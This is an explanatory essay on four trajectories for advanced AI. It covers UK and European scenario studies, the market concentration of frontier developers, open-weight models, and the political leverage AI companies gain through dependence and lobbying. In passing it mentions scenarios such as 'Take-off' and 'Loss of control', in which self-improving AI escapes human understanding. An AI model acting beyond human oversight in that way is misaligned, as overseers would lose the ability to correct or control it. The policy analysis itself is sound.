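# Four trajectories for advanced AI: dominance by a few firms, arms race, slowdown and international diplomacy

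## Four trajectories for advanced AI

Advanced AI is a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which write software, do research, hold conversations and, increasingly, work on their own for hours. How fast they will improve and who will control them are open questions, and most answers in the policy debate describe one of four trajectories. Under concentration, a few companies hold most of the capacity to build and run the leading systems, and they set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. In an arms race, rivals speed up because each fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage first. The rivals can be companies, but the term usually refers to the United States and China. In a slowdown, progress at the frontier slows because of a technical limit, restraint by companies, a law or a treaty. Under diplomacy, states govern AI by agreement with one another.

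The trajectories can combine. A government that fears a foreign rival may merge its own companies into one project, which produces both an arms race and concentration. A treaty may give licences to only a few firms.

Slowdown concerns the pace of AI development and diplomacy concerns who agrees the rules, so either can happen without the other, though many people picture a slowdown as a treaty. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that AI companies each adopt "common limits" on their models, and cross a limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival company Anthropic with its own data and a discussion of the proposal's advantages and drawbacks. If companies kept to such limits, AI would slow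 down without any agreement between states. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their chips, let an independent auditor check the figures, and move chips out of research that makes models more capable. They estimate that this would delay runaway AI self-improvement by roughly a year, and think governments should use that year to set up something more durable. It is just as possible for states to agree on safety standards while models go on improving as quickly as before.

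### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and have no access to the weights.

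Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI. Engineers often measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Writers of scenarios and treaties like this unit because an inspector can in principle count operations without judging how capable the resulting model is. But the count is only a rough guide to capability. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) FLOP to train, so a rule that started at that threshold would have missed them.

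An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps in a row towards a goal, with little supervision. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI. It matters more than automation in other fields because each generation of models can help build the next, and the cycle may get shorter each time.

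As of December 2026, that cycle has partly begun. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have started to automate more of the process of building themselves. The length of software task that a leading model could finish alone about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to figures from the evaluation group METR cited by the Government Office for Science. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting competing curves to past results and comparing how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, and people inside the leading companies now argue in public about whether to slow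 down.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold. Planners write several and test a policy against each one. For example, a ban on releasing open-weight models trained with more than a set amount of compute may work if only enormous training runs yield dangerous models. But if better methods make small runs sufficient, people can release dangerous models without breaking the ban. Planners can learn from this exercise that the ban depends on an assumption about training efficiency, even if they don't know which scenario will happen.

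Planners cannot get a probability from a scenario. A European think tank and the British government produced the two most developed public sets of scenarios, and both chose not to assign likelihoods. Detail can also mislead readers, because each addition makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. A set of scenarios contains only the futures that its writers thought worth including, so how they chose deserves as much attention as the scenarios themselves.

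### The Centre for Future Generations study

"Advanced AI: Possible futures" (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as a "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A treaty counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of models above some threshold. Other questions concern whether any developer leads by a year, whether a very large open-weight model is public, and whether the United States and China have both launched big projects to beat each other.

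The next step is morphological analysis, in which the analyst breaks a problem into factors, lists the possible states of each factor, forms every combination and removes the ones that make no sense. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers instead of judging all 512 combinations one at a time. Rejecting one pair removes the 128 combinations that contain it, a quarter of the total. The researchers also removed combinations that they found plausible but irrelevant to policy. They sorted the rest into about ten groups, which later became five scenarios with two endings each.

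About 20 experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. In the first drafts, the arms race ended in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, wary standoff was at least worth considering, so the scenario now includes both endings.

Özcan and colleagues place the scenarios on a simplified map with two axes: how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. They concede that neither axis is precisely defined and that the placements are approximate. The growth they assumed for the largest training run, which differs between scenarios, is a more definite measure of speed.

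| Scenario | Premise | Two endings | Assumed initial growth in largest training run, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | States cooperate after an AI incident | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | 3.25 times |
| Arms race | The US and China compete for supremacy | Hot war; Multipolar world | 3.25 times |
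| Take-off | AI improves itself | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | 3.5 times |

The Diplomacy and Arms race trajectories start from the same growth rate, and the team projects that the automation of AI research will proceed in the same way in both up to 2027. The two differ in their politics, which suggests that the pace of AI does not by itself determine which trajectory the world follows.

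In Take-off, AI research is automated and continues until people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. Some automation of research also occurs in Diplomacy and Arms race, but an accident, a treaty or a war interrupts it. Take-off is the only scenario with no counterpart among the four trajectories, and it could grow out of more than one of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes governments backing their national champions and rivals skipping safety work in the background to Take-off, so the scenario starts as a race with a good deal of concentration.

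The team deliberately left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, though it said such worlds are not unlikely. Anyone who treats the scenarios as a representative sample will therefore be too pessimistic about open models. The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that states would not make AI a security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. That looks too strict, because governments can race for cyber weapons or military planning tools well before AI research is automated, even if they have not yet launched the kind of project that the team's definition requires.

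A third omission, more important here, is of public backlash and of a company reaching the safety limit it had set for itself. Both were on the original list of factors, but the team dropped them from the nine because it saw them as causes that work through other factors, such as a treaty. As a result, deliberate slowdown appears mostly as part of a deal between states. An exception is The cognitive revolution, one of the endings of Take-off, in which a global consensus to slow down and reflect forms only by 2032, after AI has taken over most work. In Plateau, the slow scenario, progress slows because the technology stalls and funding runs out. The Centre for Future Generations expects governments to do relatively little in such a world, since they would feel no urgency, and to consider strict regulation or partnerships with AI companies only when progress is fast.

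The study's cutoff was April 2025, and Plateau has held up worst since then. It describes progress flattening by late 2026, but Epoch AI had found the opposite by April 2026. Progress could still stall later, but AI systems would by then be much more capable than Plateau describes.

### How the UK government divides the future

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, has now done the exercise twice. It prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, around the first international AI safety summit. Its staff started with the 32 possible combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, cut them to 13 by the same kind of analysis, and had experts vote for the final five. They deliberately included no largely benign future, because most of the experts they consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action, and the scenarios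 contained no such action. They also showed the results to members of the public, who ranked safety above capability and held government responsible for safety.

The June 2026 edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Three of these relate directly to the four trajectories. A low score for distribution means that few companies and countries control frontier AI.

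| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Global cooperation | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 3 | Limits on chips, data and current designs |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Conflict that disrupts chip supply |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | Continued scaling and better methods |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 1 | Continued scaling and better methods |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | Automated AI research |

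Even a 1 for capability stands for systems well beyond those of mid-2026, so neither of the slow scenarios is a halt.

The British set divides the possible futures differently from the Centre's. It has no separate arms race scenario; the race between the United States and China is part of Take-Off, where it leads developers to neglect safety. Concentration is clearest in Transformation Economy, where two American companies supply most of the world. Cooperation is high only in Augmented Growth, where allies agree on safety standards without slowing AI's rapid progress, and compliance is patchy. In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, by contrast, the agreement restricts what companies may release.

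No row of the table combines low capability with high cooperation, so none of the scenarios describes a world in which governments agreed to go slower or voters insisted on it. This is because the Government Office for Science left out all UK policy, so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios, and assumed throughout that neither regulation nor public backlash had stopped events from taking their course. That approach is sensible for testing a health department's plans, but it excludes much of what determines how much control citizens keep.

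So both sets of scenarios cover deliberate slowdown only briefly, though Pachocki, Kaplan, Larsen and Dean were discussing it by the end of 2026. They cover concentration and rivalry better. Neither team set out to compare its futures by how much voters and parliaments would decide in each, so that comparison needs a separate measure.

### Four tests of democratic control

Democratic control is the ability of elected and accountable institutions to make, see and reverse decisions about AI. Public agency is the broader ability of ordinary people to affect how AI is built and used, whether by voting, organising, refusing a product or going on strike. Four questions can be used to compare the trajectories on both.

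1. Who sets the pace and uses of AI? The answer can differ for the two halves. A government may decide whether hospitals or armies use a model while having no say over how quickly its developer builds the next one. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would make the commitments about pace. Under a statute, a legislature would. The rate of progress might come out the same, but voters could remove the people responsible only in the second case.

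2. Can outsiders see what developers do? For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave outside evaluators unusually deep access to evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators could at least disclose that this had happened. That is a good deal better than silence, and it still leaves a legislator taking METR's word. Anthropic has separately begun to publish figures on three things: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes.

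3. Can anyone reverse the decision? Parliaments can repeal a law. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are on the internet, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. A closed model looks easier to withdraw, since its developer can switch it off, but that gets harder with every public service and business that comes to depend on it. Habit works the same way. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say over high-level decisions and overrule the AI less and less often, until the right to overrule it means little.

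4. Does the public still hold something that decision-makers need? Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people leverage even between elections. The Government Office for Science describes the present social contract as one in which people contribute labour in exchange for resources, and warns that large-scale automation may force a fundamental change in it. In its Take-Off scenario the economy grows rapidly while unemployment rises above recession levels. A strike threatens nobody who can run the business without the strikers. How far this weakens democracy is open to dispute, because politicians who face real elections still need votes, whoever does the work. It bites hardest where elections are already weak, or where the decisions have moved to a company or a secret state project that does not answer to voters.

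## Why frontier AI is built by a few companies

A leading AI model costs a great deal to develop but very little to use for each additional question. Korinek and Vipra (2024) base their economic account of the industry on this difference in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They distinguish the large one-off cost of training a general model, the smaller one-off cost of adapting it to a particular field (fine-tuning), and the low cost of each use. Developers were competing fiercely at the time, but Korinek and Vipra thought this cost structure might push the market towards fewer firms later.

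### Fixed costs and the room for rivals

Let F be the fixed cost of developing a model, c the cost of serving one customer for a year, and Q the number of customers. The average cost per customer is

F/Q + c

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 billion and c is $50. A firm with 100 million customers then has an average cost of $70 per customer, and a firm with 10 million has an average cost of $250. If both charge $100, the larger firm earns $30 per customer and the smaller one loses $150, even if their models are equally good. The larger firm can also sell the same model for other uses, because a model that edits prose can also check computer code or plan a holiday. This advantage, which economists call an economy of scope, makes it harder for a newcomer to survive by specializing in one use.

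Price competition makes fixed costs harder to recover. If two products are nearly identical, each seller undercuts the other until the price is close to the marginal cost, c, and almost nothing remains to pay the fixed cost, F. The AI market looked much like this in November 2024. The top two models were 37 points apart on LMSYS, a public ranking in which users judge which of two models answered better. That gap gave the leader about a 55% chance of winning a comparison (1/(1 + 10^(−37/400))). Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Investors can cover the losses for some years, but eventually some firms have to leave, merge or offer something the others don't.

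How many firms can survive depends on how fast demand grows compared with F, the amount each firm must spend to stay at the frontier. If all customers together pay M above the cost of serving them, roughly M/F firms can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. If F triples in a year and M stays the same, the market has room for a third as many firms.

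But demand has grown at least as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue is not the same as M, and neither measures profit. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that expenses were two to three times revenue at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Still, the growth helps explain why rising fixed costs have not yet reduced the industry to one or two firms.

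Running costs have also become a larger share of spending than the 2024 account suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. A company in that position needs more chips to double its customers, while a seller of ordinary software can do so at almost no extra cost.

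### Chips, clouds, data and people

Chips are the most concentrated part of the industry. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual chips for AI. Google is the main exception to this reliance on Nvidia among the big buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that runs on chips it designed.

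Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few others could match their spending, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects at $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

A company may use more or fewer chips for frontier AI than it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while Google and Meta use many of their chips to recommend videos and posts, and Google also rents chips to outsiders. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips each developer used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

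| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

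The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at that time at perhaps 16 million, so the five used well under half. A smaller developer could still rent a lot of compute, but that may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world is. If the two together hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year and passes 80% in five years. The spare capacity could therefore go quickly, although this calculation is deliberately naive, since chipmakers and power companies may not keep up.

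There are already signs that AI chips are scarce. The hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the first large data centre, and part of the second, of its competitor xAI. More chips also need more electricity. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

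The large cloud companies also invest in the AI developers they supply. Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon are investors in Anthropic. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's models for a share of the revenue, as MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* explains, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030. One company can therefore be an independent developer's investor, chip supplier, reseller and competitor.

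Some of these relationships end in what Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy". In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Competition authorities took an interest in the deal because it resembled a takeover, even though the companies did not merge.

Data also favours large companies, because developers are running out of good public text and firms that already run search engines, email services and video sites have private stocks of their own. Publishers have begun to restrict access too, and in one count 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can get round the shortage by having models generate training material, but that uses compute, so it most helps companies with plenty of chips.

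Researchers also go where the chips are, because they can't test ideas at the frontier without them. Higher pay draws them to the same companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice as high.

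### The "Big AI" storyline

Özcan and colleagues combine most of these forces in one story, Big AI. It begins in mid-2025 with three American companies nearly tied for the lead and two more close behind. Researchers change employers for pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and take trade secrets with them. As fresh text runs out, companies offer deep discounts to customers who let them train on their interactions. The companies also use their own AI agents for engineering, and research goes 50% faster than in 2024, though people still have to supply the original ideas.

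The number of companies competing at the frontier then shrinks. Export controls keep China short of chips, and European developers fall 12 to 18 months behind. Deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open-weight models, while investors and fear of liability lead developers to keep their best systems closed. Mergers leave three dominant developers. Venture capitalists stop backing newcomers at the frontier and instead fund companies that build on the three developers' systems.

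In the story, the three firms hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. They care more about keeping users engaged than about capability, and office workers use their tools because there is no workable alternative. The two endings differ in what the firms do with their dominance.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100.

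The three firms in Big AI hold 85% of the market between them. If their shares are equal, each holds 28.3%, and the squares of the three shares add up to about 2,400. That is the lowest possible score for three firms with a combined 85%. Shares of 50%, 25% and 10% would give 3,225. The other 15% of the market adds 225 points if a single firm has it and almost nothing if it is split among many tiny ones.

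American competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. The 2023 merger guidelines treat a merger as presumptively illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The previous limits were 2,500 and 200, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The guidelines call markets above 1,800 "highly concentrated", according to the Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer. A merger between two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares, which would be about 1,600 points if two of the three firms in Big AI merged.

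Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, announced in February 2025 that the guidelines still applied under the Trump administration, according to Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*. The agencies can rewrite them without asking Congress, so the 1,800 threshold is a convention that could change again. It also applies only to mergers, so a company that reaches 40% of the market by selling a better model breaks no rule by doing so.

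The generative AI market of 2026 is probably near or above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. By August, annual revenue rates were about $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI (You and Bye). Estimates of the whole market ranged from $175 billion in June to nearly $200 billion in August. Using the larger estimate, the two companies have shares of about 33% and 20%, which contribute roughly 1,460 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Using the smaller one, they contribute about 1,900. Other companies' shares would add to either total. However, Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own cut, so Anthropic's share looks larger by comparison. The June market estimate is also too old for a fair comparison with August revenues.

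The market looks like a duopoly when only start-ups are counted. In May 2026 The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* left out Google, Microsoft and every other established company. A combined share of 89% for two firms gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,960.

By this index, ownership of compute is less concentrated than either. The five hyperscalers together own 71%. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46 points evenly, the five contribute about 1,150 to the index. However, the index counts them as independent rivals and leaves out their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

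### How far behind the others are

Market shares measure current sales, but the time a rival needs to match the leader helps indicate whether another company could take over.

Hardly any time separates the big American developers. In data that Epoch AI gathered up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on an index that combines many benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error overlap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

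Epoch AI also used such scores to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day between January and late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up to. An earlier analysis, covering 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

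Delays are longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months. The true gaps may be somewhat larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones that their developers can prepare for.

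Even so, four to seven months is a short delay for companies with around a tenth of the leaders' compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, scored 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much.

Better algorithms account for some of this. The Centre for Future Generations uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.7 over six months, which leaves a factor of six or seven to explain.

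Distillation could supply a good part of the rest. The industry now uses the term loosely to mean training a weaker model on many answers from a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere.

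Ideas also spread through published papers and through staff who change employers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Ho doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap, because leading companies also copy from the others and hire their staff. That seems right about overtaking the leaders, but copying and distillation together have so far been enough for other developers to stay only half a year behind.

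For many buyers, a model half a year behind the frontier is good enough. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models within a year. The price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Falling prices limit what the leading companies can charge for all but their newest models.

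Open-weight development is vulnerable because somebody has to pay for it. In February 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) noted that every open model in the discussion over the past year had come from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always come from Meta. Meta has since moved towards closed releases, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Customers outside China benefit from these models, but the supply depends on a handful of companies that could stop giving them away.

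### Automated research and unreleased models

Companies behind the leader have kept up so far partly because all developers were improving at a similar speed. If everyone improves equally fast, a four-month lead stays at four months. Automated AI research could change this. A company with a better model can use it to do better research and improve faster than its rivals, so a small lead can grow by itself. More compute adds to the effect, since the company can run more copies of the model and test more of their ideas.

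In April 2026 Ho judged the gains from using AI in AI research to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Use has climbed steeply since then. By October the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers were using, at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That figure measures research inputs rather than results, and researchers may be using much of this work for things that barely matter. The Centre for Future Generations expects open-weight developers to be unable to keep up with the frontier if a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research takes hold.

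The history so far gives some reason for doubt. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and AI industries, divides language model development into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era one company jumped ahead, then others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. A lead that widens in any one year may therefore be the start of another such cycle. To show that automated research had changed the pattern, a lead would have to keep growing after rivals had had time to copy the leader's methods, say for a year or more.

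Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far ahead the leading AI developers are. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and its index can only include models with enough public test results. The published gap of four to seven months is therefore between open-weight models and the models the leaders have chosen to show, so the leaders' real advantage may be larger.

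Holding models back can also increase concentration, even when the motive is safety. Rivals can't distil a model that they can't query, while its owner can still use it for research. But the owner loses sales, which pay for its chips, so a company under commercial pressure may not be able to keep its best model to itself for long.

### One firm, a few or many

The evidence suggests that a few firms are at the frontier and many others are some months behind, with no sign of a settled monopoly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and Google and Meta had models of similar quality.

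Entering the market has become much harder, though. When xAI reached the top three in 2024, 17 months after its founding, Korinek and Vipra took it as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. Two years later, xAI had become part of SpaceX, ranked fifth in compute and was renting out its data centres. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few new companies could raise that much, and those that could would have to bid for the same scarce chips.

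Big AI was therefore broadly right about money and compute and too confident about the rest. In it, Chinese developers serve only their home market and open-weight models face a crackdown. But in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

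Governments could still crack down on open-weight models. In October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. If governments responded by banning the release of such models, they would remove the main competition that leading developers face from less capable models. A hospital or small business that can now choose among a dozen adequate models would then have to accept whatever terms the few remaining developers offered.

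## How control of AI can become political power

When a hospital depends on an AI developer and has to accept its terms, the developer's power is commercial. That power becomes political when the customer is a government, or when so many employers and voters rely on the developer that no government wants to upset it. AI companies and their investors can also spend money to influence who writes the laws and what goes into them. If AI becomes capable enough, a small group could seize power outright, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose help every past coup has needed. Such a group could abolish elections and courts, which dependence and political spending weaken but do not remove.

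### Dependence as a veto

Özcan and colleagues describe the effects of dependence in Silicon Blackmail, one of the two endings of Big AI. By late 2027 the three dominant American companies have realised how much leverage they have. They first use it in negotiations with business customers over prices and access to company data. Then the EU proposes data protection rules that would limit how the companies use training data. The companies coordinate their response and warn that they would have to give Europeans a worse service, or perhaps leave.

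They are not entirely bluffing, because a separate version for Europe would be expensive and difficult to build. Large European companies that rely on the systems warn that losing access could eliminate millions of jobs. After months of talks, the EU weakens the rules, receives small concessions on data storage and transparency reports, and presents the result as a victory.

The same thing happens in several American states in 2028, when they propose audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring and lending and the companies threaten to stop operating there. The states might all prefer stricter rules, but none wants to lose the service while its neighbours keep it. By 2029 elections still take place and legislatures have all their formal powers, but lawmakers write their bills to avoid provoking the companies, so the companies seldom need to threaten anyone openly.

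Whether a government gives way depends on how much it would lose and for how long. Let p be the probability that the company carries out its threat, L the loss for each month without the service, T the number of months needed to replace it, and V the value that the government places on the new rule. A government that weighs only these things backs down if

p × L × T > V

Suppose L is €20 billion, V is €10 billion and officials put p at 10%. If a replacement takes a year, the expected loss is €24 billion and the government drops the rule. If it takes two months, the expected loss is €4 billion and the government keeps it.

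Open-weight models matter to governments as well as to consumers, because an agency that already has an adequate model on its own machines can switch away from a supplier quickly. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Many agencies would therefore have to run their replacement model in a data centre owned by one of the companies they were trying to leave.

The weakest part of Silicon Blackmail is the coordination among the three companies. If only one company left Europe, the other two would take its customers, so a threat by one company would mostly hurt that company. A joint threat would probably break EU law on agreements between competitors. Özcan and colleagues reply that fines and antitrust enforcement don't work against companies whose services everyone needs every day, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the companies might not need an agreement,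 because each could decide separately that the rule was too costly.

Technology companies have carried out threats of this kind. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Canada kept the law, and Google, which had made a similar threat, agreed to pay C$100 million a year. But Canadians could still read the news elsewhere. A health service that had rebuilt its records and staffing around one supplier's AI agents would lose far more each month if that supplier cut it off, and would need longer to recover.

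In the other ending, The Agent Economy, people depend on AI at least as much. By 2029 agents do about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy, and the leading companies are together worth more than the annual output of most countries. Unemployment rises among graduates and protests grow, although many protesters use AI services themselves. Some customers pay extra for human-made goods. The companies don't threaten governments, and the public loses power mainly because employers need fewer workers.

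The companies in The Agent Economy could make the same threats as those in Silicon Blackmail but don't, and Özcan and colleagues describe no law or institution that explains this restraint. A government in that position would learn how freely it could act only when it tried to pass a law the companies strongly opposed.

### Lobbying and campaign money

A veto over whole governments is still fiction, but AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, up from $1.93 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*). Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026,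 according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise in AI companies' lobbying to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

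These are small sums for companies of this size. At their early-summer rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would spend less than $13 million a year on lobbying, or about $1 for every $8,000 of the revenue they were earning by August. They could spend many times more with little effect on their finances.

Campaign contributions are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of executives and investors gave to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Some of the groups that received this money do not have to disclose their donors.

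Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, provided the model for the AI industry's political spending. As Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the PAC builds an enormous fund and uses it to punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation and reward friends in both parties. The money can deter regulation even when it isn't spent, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may avoid the subject.

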